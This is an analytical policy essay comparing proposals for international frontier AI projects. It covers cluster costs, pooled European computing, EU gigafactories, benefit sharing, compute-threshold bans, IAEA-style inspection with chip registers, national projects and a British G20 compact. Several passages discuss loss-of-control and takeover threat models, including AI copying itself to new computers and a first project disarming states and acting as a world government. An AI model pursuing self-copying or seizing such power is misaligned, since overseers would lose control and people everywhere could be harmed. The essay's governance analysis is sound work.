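The projections apply past growth rates to the estimated costs of Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI, and of the cluster that trained its predecessor. By these figures, the leading clusters of 2026, 2027 and 2028 would cost $37 billion in total. The Centre's budget would therefore barely cover one leading cluster a year, with little or nothing left for staff, electricity or research. The members could instead buy one large cluster and keep it for several years, but it would gradually fall behind.

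The training costs in the table exclude salaries and the many experiments and failed attempts behind each released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training of released models. Other forecasters expect much higher costs. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had anticipated training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

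Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Extending the projection in the table by two years gives only $38 billion. Part of the gap may come from confusing a run with the cluster it runs on. Abecassis and colleagues cite one other trillion-dollar forecast, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and it is for a cluster. If Forethought is right, the eight smaller founders would owe about $167 billion for a single run, a little under 1 per cent of their combined annual output. Governments have spent that much in emergencies. A $10 trillion project would cost more than the US federal government spends in a year, and Forethought doubts that politicians would agree to it.

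Private spending is already far above any of the public budgets. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion in combined capital spending for the year, mostly on AI. The Centre's annual budget is about 2 per cent of that. The companies' data centres also serve billions of users, so the comparison slightly overstates the gap. However, those users provide the revenue for the next training run, and a public laboratory would start without any.

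### Whether pooled computing would suffice

Abecassis and colleagues argue that the computers that bridge powers have, plan or could soon obtain are probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take much more investment. In the October 2025 count, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. Epoch AI's data cover only a minority of the world's AI computers, so the real totals are much higher.

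The claim was reasonable for the frontier of 2025. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so running all 79,000 for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, gives:

79,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The G7 countries other than the United States could therefore have matched that amount of compute in about six months, if they had been able to link all their chips and had used them for nothing else.

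Matching the frontier of 2028 looks much harder. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, which is close to the recent trend, a leading run in 2028 will take about 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The EU's planned Gigafactories will be the largest addition to bridge-power computing. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry programme, lists their minimum sizes as 75,000 chips at four sites and 100,000 at three, or 600,000 in total. If each chip were as powerful as those in the Centre's 2024 estimate, the total would equal 1.35 million H100s, more than all the American computers in the October 2025 count. Even so, all seven sites together would need almost two years to finish one leading run, or about nine and a half months if runs grew only threefold each year.

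American companies have kept expanding since that count. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. That order alone could exceed the combined minimum for all the Gigafactories, and its chips were due about two years earlier.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that resources matter less than how developers use them, citing DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and the price of the chips. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A developer can save a great deal by learning from a stronger model, but it cannot overtake the leader that way. Mistral is a weaker example now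 than in 2025 because it has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, Associated Press).

Better methods help projects that are behind. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about two years without buying more chips, provided it learned the improved methods. But the leader would use the same methods to move further ahead, and companies now publish few of their best methods.

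So pooled computing would probably give bridge powers a good model one or two years behind the best. That model would protect them if an American company cut off access to its models, and it might be enough for most government work. But Abecassis and colleagues themselves reject a strategy of closely following the leaders. They argue that the leaders earn the revenue to pull further ahead, that weaker models hold back the whole economy, and that the gap could grow quickly once AI can do AI research. If they are right, a partnership that stays two years behind would not achieve its purpose.

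Their best answer is that the partnership could compete on new training methods and reliability instead of size. Hospitals, banks and governments need reliability before they can depend on AI. The partnership would not have to please shareholders, so it could make longer-term bets. This is plausible, but it depends on a research breakthrough that larger companies are also looking for. Abecassis and colleagues also note that the money would not be wasted if the partnership fell short, since members would still have better datasets, more researchers and public computers.

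### What European governments have funded

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since used similar language for its Gigafactories and for some research grants. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes up to seven sites that private consortia would build and run. The EU and participating states would buy computing time at the sites, which would guarantee part of the sites' income, but governments would not own them.

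The announced public funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is €10 billion, which the Commission hopes will attract another €20 billion from investors. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each of the four smaller sites could receive up to €500 million from the EU and each of the three larger ones up to €1 billion, with states matching these sums. But the EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion share, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The other €4 billion, for the second phase, depends on a budget that the EU has not yet adopted.

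The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If states only match that, public money will pay for about a third of the equipment. A joint project that received the whole public share of computing time might then have access to about 200,000 chips across seven sites. Large American cloud companies could be among the main customers for the remaining computing time, and Open Future notes that their services there may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions.

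The programme is also late. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment and an earlier informal call had drawn 77 proposals. In November five companies, including Nokia and Telia, announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

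The trouble seems to lie more with governments. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the smaller sites until 4 February 2027 because some member states had not finished their budget procedures. The organisers expect each site to open within eighteen months of selection, which means the second half of 2028 at best. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five Gigafactories by 2027. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026), a period that would end before the first site opened.

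Two other programmes spread money more widely, and neither would train a frontier model under joint control. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes a plan by 19 EU countries to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes RAISE, a scheme that collects models, software and computing time from donors such as Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind for scientists to use.

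Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of playing with words. Hoos also co-wrote the bridge-power proposal. In their view, CERN succeeded because it had a treaty, independence from companies and individual governments, scientists as well as officials on its council, long-term public money, one main site, and researchers who later took their knowledge home. The criticism is fair when applied to the Gigafactories, which are private data centres with a large public customer. But their list is less convincing as a complete plan for frontier AI. Relying only on public funding would shrink an already small budget, and even CERN accepted pledges of about $1 billion from private donors in December 2025 for its next collider.

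The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closer to what Hoos and Irgens want. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it will be non-profit, with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

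EFAI is the closest governments have come to founding a joint facility, but it is small. A billion euros would pay for roughly one leading training run at the 2026 price in the table. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts EFAI's computing supply at 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips are like the H100, they would provide 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, less than a third of what xAI used for Grok 4. The laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, which is a sensible choice for that budget. It could become a frontier developer if one of those ideas worked and the seven governments then multiplied their support.

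European ambitions are larger than this. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be three times the EU's share in late 2025, and the world total is growing very fast.

### How members and non-members would share the benefits

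Because CERN publishes its results, its members gain mainly from contracts and trained people. Each ITER member gets access to the technology developed for the project, whatever its share of the cost. Neither organisation has had to divide large profits, but Intelsat did. It also charged every user the same price for the same service, whether or not the user's country was a member, so poor countries with little traffic paid the same rate as users of the busy transatlantic routes.

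Abecassis and colleagues would let the founding members decide whether the partnership licenses its models to members, runs them centrally and gives members access, or releases them openly. Licensing rights could be equal or grow with each country's contribution. Abecassis and colleagues want domestic companies to have cheap, guaranteed access so they can build products on the shared model without paying to train their own. Cheap access would leave less profit to share, and open release would leave almost none, so a government hoping to recover its investment might prefer a higher price than its own companies would.

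Forethought's plan is more definite. Members would share the profits and could buy advanced chips. Countries in good standing would get equity, access to models and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft treaty does not define. Dividing half of these countries' 10 per cent of the equity equally and half by population would have odd results.

If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and all 186 or so countries outside the founding group were in good standing, Nigeria would receive about $1.9 billion, or $8 per person. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive about $270 million, or $27,000 per person. The US share would be about $1,500 per person, and the average outside the founding countries would be $13 per person.

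Distributing the whole 10 per cent by population would remove the windfall for tiny states but raise the average Nigerian's share only from $8 to $13. For most of the world, the price and quality of access would matter far more than the dividend. Under Forethought's draft, the American majority could set both by itself, unless setting them counted as a deployment decision. A rule like Intelsat's, with one price for every country in good standing, would cost the project little and stop the members from using prices to reward or punish outsiders.

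## Whether training elsewhere must stop, and whether inspection would suffice

A joint facility that lets other developers keep training frontier models may just add one more competitor. If its members instead ban frontier training everywhere else, someone has to check every country with enough chips to break the ban. But inspectors who could do that could also enforce safety rules on existing companies, so the members might not need a facility.

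The bridge-power partnership would not ban training elsewhere and would add another developer, although one that started a year or two behind would put little competitive pressure on the leaders. OpenSeek would merge two leading laboratories and leave the rest free to compete. MAGIC, CIGI's joint laboratory and Intelsat for AGI would all restrict outside training, but they differ widely in what they would prohibit.

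### What each ban would forbid

MAGIC's members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, because the companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. The order would not cover developers such as Meta and xAI that train in their own data centres. In the longer term, members would keep a directory of AI chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out of MAGIC or broke its rules.

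Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use a system's assessed risk, rather than a fixed compute threshold, to decide whether it must be confined to the joint laboratory. Each state would have to keep forbidden systems off its territory and let inspectors monitor its AI sites. A limit based on risk does not go out of date when training methods improve. But the scientific commission would have to judge systems before they were built, so it would probably use training compute as well.

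Forethought would require the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. A country outside the project would remain in good standing and could trade in AI products as long as it stayed below the limit, but would lose all AI-related trade if it went above. That penalty would be severe for a country that imports its chips and models. It would be weakest against China, which is the country most able to defy the limit because it makes many of its own chips and trains its own models.

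The draft treaty requires countries to stay "verifiably" below the limit but creates no inspectorate to verify this. It also lets the project change the limit as methods improve. Changing the limit is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the American majority could apparently set it for the whole world.

A fourth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), has no joint facility at the start and much lower limits. It would require monitoring of every training run above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain an existing model, because many capable models are already public and nobody can recall them.

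The gap between these numbers is easier to see in hours. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Inspectors would care more about the smallest cluster that could break the limit in a training run of ordinary length. The table uses a 90-day run and the Centre for Future Generations' estimate of the power needed per chip for its European facility.

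| Limit (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues (monitoring) | 4 minutes | 3 | 2 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC (ban) | 7 hours | 320 | 210 kilowatts |
| 10²⁶ | Belfield's frontier in 2024 | 29 days | 32,000 | 21 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | Forethought (ban without approval) | 290 days | 320,000 | 210 megawatts |

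A government can hardly hide a site that draws 210 megawatts, because the site shows up in satellite photographs and on the electricity grid. But 320 H100s, or two racks of newer chips, would fit in a basement. Forethought's ban would therefore need inspectors at perhaps a few dozen sites, while MAGIC's would need a record of where nearly every advanced chip in the world is.

### How a fixed limit goes out of date

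xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year, the leading runs of 2026 took about 2 × 10²⁷. Developers seldom publish the figure, so this is only an extrapolation. It would put the largest current models at twice Forethought's limit and 2,000 times MAGIC's. Even DeepSeek's V3, a comparatively cheap model, took about three times MAGIC's limit.

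A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year. Three years after the MAGIC proposal, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP should therefore achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute in 2023, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 used. A developer could now obey MAGIC's ban and still train a model about as good as GPT-4, which the ban was meant to keep anyone from exceeding.

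Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this and would lower the limit over time. To hold performance at its 2023 level, MAGIC would need a limit of about 4 × 10²² FLOP today, which about a dozen H100s could reach in three months. Each cut would bring thousands more universities and small companies under the ban, even though they had done nothing new, and governments would find it harder each year to justify stopping them.

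Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as compute, which closes the gap in principle. But inspectors can't track research the way they count chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips. AI systems also now do a growing share of that work. A compute limit would slow AI progress a good deal, especially if members kept lowering it, but would not stop it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes the same point about any cap on training compute, even one below what developers already use.

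### Intelsat's single system

Intelsat's founders also committed themselves, in a 1964 agreement, to a single global commercial satellite system. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, a member that planned a separate international system first had to consult Intelsat, which would consider whether the new satellites would interfere with its own or cause it "significant economic harm". Intelsat's assembly could then only make a recommendation. Satellites for national security were exempt.

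Regional systems came first. Indonesia launched its own satellite in 1976 and later leased capacity to its neighbours. European countries founded Eutelsat, which had a satellite in orbit by 1983, and the Arab states launched theirs in 1985. These countries were members of Intelsat. They went through the consultation and then built the systems they had planned.

The more serious challenge came from the United States, which had designed the rule. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international satellite systems. American regulators began approving them the next year, at first on condition that they did not connect to the public telephone network. PanAmSat, a private American company, launched its first satellite in 1988.

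In December of that year, telephone companies also opened the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, which could carry about 40,000 calls at once. The single-system rule had never covered cables. Intelsat carried roughly two-thirds of the world's international telephone calls in the mid-1980s, but it lost much of that business to fibre-optic cables, which its treaty did not mention.

Both failures could recur in AI. A limit on training runs covers only one route to a capable model, just as Intelsat's rule covered only one route for a telephone call, and developers would look for others. As in Intelsat, the member with the most votes could also be the one best able to leave when its interests changed. The erosion of Intelsat's position did little harm, since callers got lower prices and Intelsat survived as a company. The erosion of an AI facility's exclusivity would be more dangerous,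 because a single outside project might be enough to restart the race.

A stricter rule might have lasted longer. Intelsat had no inspectors or penalties, whereas Forethought's proposal would cut violators off from trade. But inspectors would not have preserved Intelsat's rule, because its members could easily see one another's satellites, so they knew about every breach and chose to allow it.

### A treaty and an inspectorate

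Some opponents of a joint facility would instead have governments agree on red lines, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself to new computers without permission, and create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that developers respected them. Nobody would have to merge companies, choose a host or share model weights. Inspection would also be cheap. The IAEA spends less than €200 million a year on nuclear inspections, while Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of one leading computing cluster in 2026 at $5.7 billion.

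The concentrated supply chain for AI chips would help inspectors. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He would pair his International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have an identity number and be listed in a register. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late or missing response might mean that the chip was being used for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, so companies could keep their methods secret.

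Nuclear history is less reassuring. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but discovered its secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it. Its inspectors detected cheating in North Korea in 1992 but could only report it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI inspectorate would need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, and governments willing to act within weeks on what it found.

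AI inspectors would also have to look for something less definite than uranium. A red line based on what a model can do would reflect the danger most closely, but developers often discover an ability only after training. Inspectors could verify a compute limit in advance, but it would be a poor guide to danger and would need constant revision. A sensible treaty would use both, with inspectors selecting runs to examine by how much compute they use, then testing the model's abilities to decide whether a run may continue.

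Inspection alone could probably provide the safety benefits of a ban on training runs as large as Forethought's, if the United States and China both wanted the ban. Giving them a reason to want it is harder. Goldstein and Salib call disarmament in AI a "nonstarter" because of the benefits each country would give up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons. A joint facility could offer a similar incentive in an AI treaty, since its members would give up their own frontier training but still get a frontier model.

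That is a better argument for a facility than any based on detecting cheating. It also means the inspectorate has to be set up before the facility, or at least at the same time. Belfield treats the agency, the chip agreement and the allied project as parts of one system, and his agency would start small, with joint testing of models and a network of national institutes. Nuclear governance also began with the agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it is best known for enforcing.

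### Regulated companies with many owners

The simplest alternative is to leave development with private companies and regulate them better. Company law and property rights are old and well tested, while no government has ever run a frontier AI project. Several companies can try different approaches to safety, so one bad decision does not bind everybody. A government also has the power to order any company on its territory to stop, which would be hard to do with a project owned by nine governments.

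Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* is the most careful version of this position. He proposes that one or more AGI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, perhaps with any one country limited to about 20 per cent. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and some votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Putting data centres in several countries would give the government a stronger reason to keep that promise.

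Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the arrangement, because powerful people everywhere would lose money if a government seized the company. It would also give rival countries an alternative to racing, since they could buy a stake.

Bostrom also claims that, by one measure, an open stock market is slightly fairer than an American government project. The measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and divided it equally among Americans, the global coefficient would be 0.96, because about 96 per cent of humanity would get nothing.

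Forethought's joint project, however, does better than open investment on the same measure. Suppose every government shared its returns equally among its citizens. The coefficient would then be about 0.60 if the shares for sale were spread evenly over the rest of the world, and about 0.85 if a handful of rich investors bought them all. Both figures are lower than the one for open investment. Bostrom could reply that taxes on the company's profits would narrow the gap, and that Forethought's project may never exist, whereas people can already buy shares in several AI developers.

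Open investment is weakest on security. A 20 per cent stake would give China dividends and some votes, but not the model. If the Chinese government feared that American AI could disable its nuclear weapons, dividends would do little to reassure it. Bostrom expects the host to be tempted to restrict foreign sales of the best systems. If several companies competed, each would still lose ground by pausing. A single company would reduce racing but bring back most of the worries about a monopoly, with shareholders in place of governments. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

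### A national project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The argument for such a project is mainly that it would avoid the difficulties of a joint facility. One government would choose the site, vet the staff and decide within hours whether to halt a run. It would not need to bargain over votes or worry about a host seizing the computers, since it would be the host. The project could start without other countries' agreement, and if it absorbed the leading American companies, it would also end the race among them.

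An American crash programme would not end the race with China, and could make it worse. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because neither side could measure the other's AI the way it counts missiles, and a state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack first. Both sides might also cut corners on safety until humanity lost control of the systems. Rendall et al. think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a crash programme could provoke it into racing.

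They have doubts about the war scenario themselves. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extremely dangerous. The third danger, that competitors neglect safety, requires fewer assumptions because it can happen without anyone planning it.

A leader's time for safety work depends on the size of its lead. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. A national project could pause for part of that time, but would then have to resume or fall behind. Forethought thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable at the right moment. But seven months is short compared with the time it has taken researchers to understand the models they already have.

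### Would a joint project end the race?

Forethought argues that pooling the allies' resources would give the project a longer lead than the United States could achieve alone, and so more time to pause. The project's larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, which would offset some of that advantage. Forethought accepts this in exchange for the ability to pause and resume development.

The allies' own computers would add little to the lead. In the October 2025 count, the other G7 countries had about 7 per cent as much computing capacity as the United States. They would contribute more by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside the project. But the United States has already persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict such sales without offering them a share in AGI, so the allies might extend the lead by only a few months.

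Goldstein and Salib's laboratory addresses the cause of the race between the United States and China more directly than any of the other designs. If neither government gains by rushing, both can do more work on safety.

But the distrust that leads Goldstein and Salib to propose a joint laboratory could return. Chinese and American researchers would learn everything discovered at OpenSeek and could take it home. Either government could then start a small secret project from OpenSeek's latest methods, add one improvement and pull ahead, which would be easier than beating OpenSeek from scratch. Each side would suspect the other of trying this and would want to count the other's chips. OpenSeek would therefore need inspections in both countries, even though Goldstein and Salib propose no ban on training elsewhere. If the inspections worked well, the two governments would have much of what they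 needed for a treaty without OpenSeek. They would still have a reason to keep OpenSeek, because a treaty that only limited AI would give them nothing to share.

### Who would control the only facility

An exclusive facility that succeeded would hold the most powerful technology in the world, and nobody could compete with it. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, take this worry further than most critics. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines, disarm other states and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a de facto world government. By default, its AI would obey the project's governing board.

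They use this to argue for a joint project, reasoning that somebody will be first and that several governments are safer than one. In a deliberately simple model, they suppose that a democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. The risk is then 20 per cent with one leader in charge, but 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, if four leaders all have to agree.

The result depends heavily on the voting rule. Under Forethought's rule for major decisions, six of the nine founders would have to agree, and the model gives a risk of about 0.3 per cent. The risk would return to 20 per cent for ordinary decisions, on which the United States could act alone, or if an American president could take over the data centres and keep them running. A treaty between nine governments lowers the risk only if eight of them can actually stop the ninth.

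The model also treats the leaders as statistically independent, but democracies often turn towards strongmen in the same years and for similar reasons. In a reply to the essay, a reader who signs as Ebenezer Dukakis warns of such correlated failures and would rather design a system that can survive many at once. Another reader doubts that elections and courts would restrain officials who could seize so much power so quickly, since no democracy has been in that situation. He would prefer to train AI on many small computers with many owners. That would be very inefficient at present, and it would make a dangerous model almost impossible to stop.

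Forethought's main hesitations include concentration of power, bureaucracy and poor decisions. Its draft would forbid an AI loyal to any one country or person. That is a good rule, but if the AI is loyal to the board instead, much depends on who controls the board. MacAskill and Hadshar would also make the first arrangements explicitly temporary, to avoid designing a permanent world government in a hurry. As with Intelsat's interim terms, this helps only if the strongest member still needs the others when they renegotiate.

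Competing companies would spread power more widely, at least for a while. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that a government would step in once a company became powerful enough to threaten it, creating an unplanned national project. This seems likely if AI progress is very sudden. If progress is slower, several companies and countries might reach AGI within a year or two of one another, and an exclusive facility would create a monopoly that would not otherwise exist. The case for exclusivity therefore depends on how fast AI progresses, which nobody can forecast with confidence.

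An inspectorate would concentrate much less power than a joint facility because it would own no frontier model. Its officials could abuse their access to leak secrets or harass a company, but a register of chips would not enable them to take over the world.

### A joint project as the way out of a halt

Most exclusive designs start the facility and the ban together. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would halt dangerous development first, and they treat a joint project as a way to resume it. Their conditions for ending the agreement include a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution, broad agreement among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse.

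Imposing the ban first partly resolves the dilemma, because inspectors would keep everyone below the limit while governments settled votes, sites and staff. The facility would open only when its members had a reason to train something more powerful, and the original limits would still bind outsiders. Nobody would have to rush to build a frontier developer to catch up with companies that were still advancing.

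Finke compares a joint project with other conditions that governments might set for relaxing agreed caps on training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement. A joint project scores well on verifiability, since everyone can see whether it exists. It scores only moderately on accuracy, because a project could exist while its models were still dangerous. It scores badly on sovereignty and precedent.

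Finke also sees a trap. If the agreement named a country that had to take part in the project, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by staying away. And governments might hesitate to create a body more powerful than any of them, in which case the condition would never be met and the halt would have no end. He recommends a more flexible arrangement:

- The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them.
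- If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end.
- A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest developer has taken to build a frontier data centre.

None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined defines a point of success at which the whole treaty would end. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. This gap matters more for AI, because the forgone benefits and the temptation to quit would both grow every year. Finke's five-year deadline is a reasonable compromise, but companies would also know when to have their chips and researchers ready. A joint project would at least give them somewhere to go before then.

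No government has agreed to a halt of this kind. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in 2026, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

### The Manchester Compact

The most ambitious proposal from a major government in late 2026 involves neither a halt nor a shared laboratory. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

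- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries its help. The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning is close to the argument for MAGIC, but the announcement includes no limit on training and no penalty for breaking the rules.

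The compact most closely resembles the early stages of Belfield's inspectorate, in which national institutes test models and governments agree on common standards before anyone audits a data centre. The compact would leave private companies in charge of development. Independent experts who "can check" a developer might have wide powers or almost none, depending on the standards. METR's team at Anthropic might already satisfy a weak reading of that wording.

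Britain also intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That may encourage other countries to negotiate, but Britain will enter the talks without having imposed the rules at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so the talks could show fairly soon whether they will let outsiders examine their developers. If they refuse even that, they are very unlikely to accept the inspections that an exclusive facility would require.
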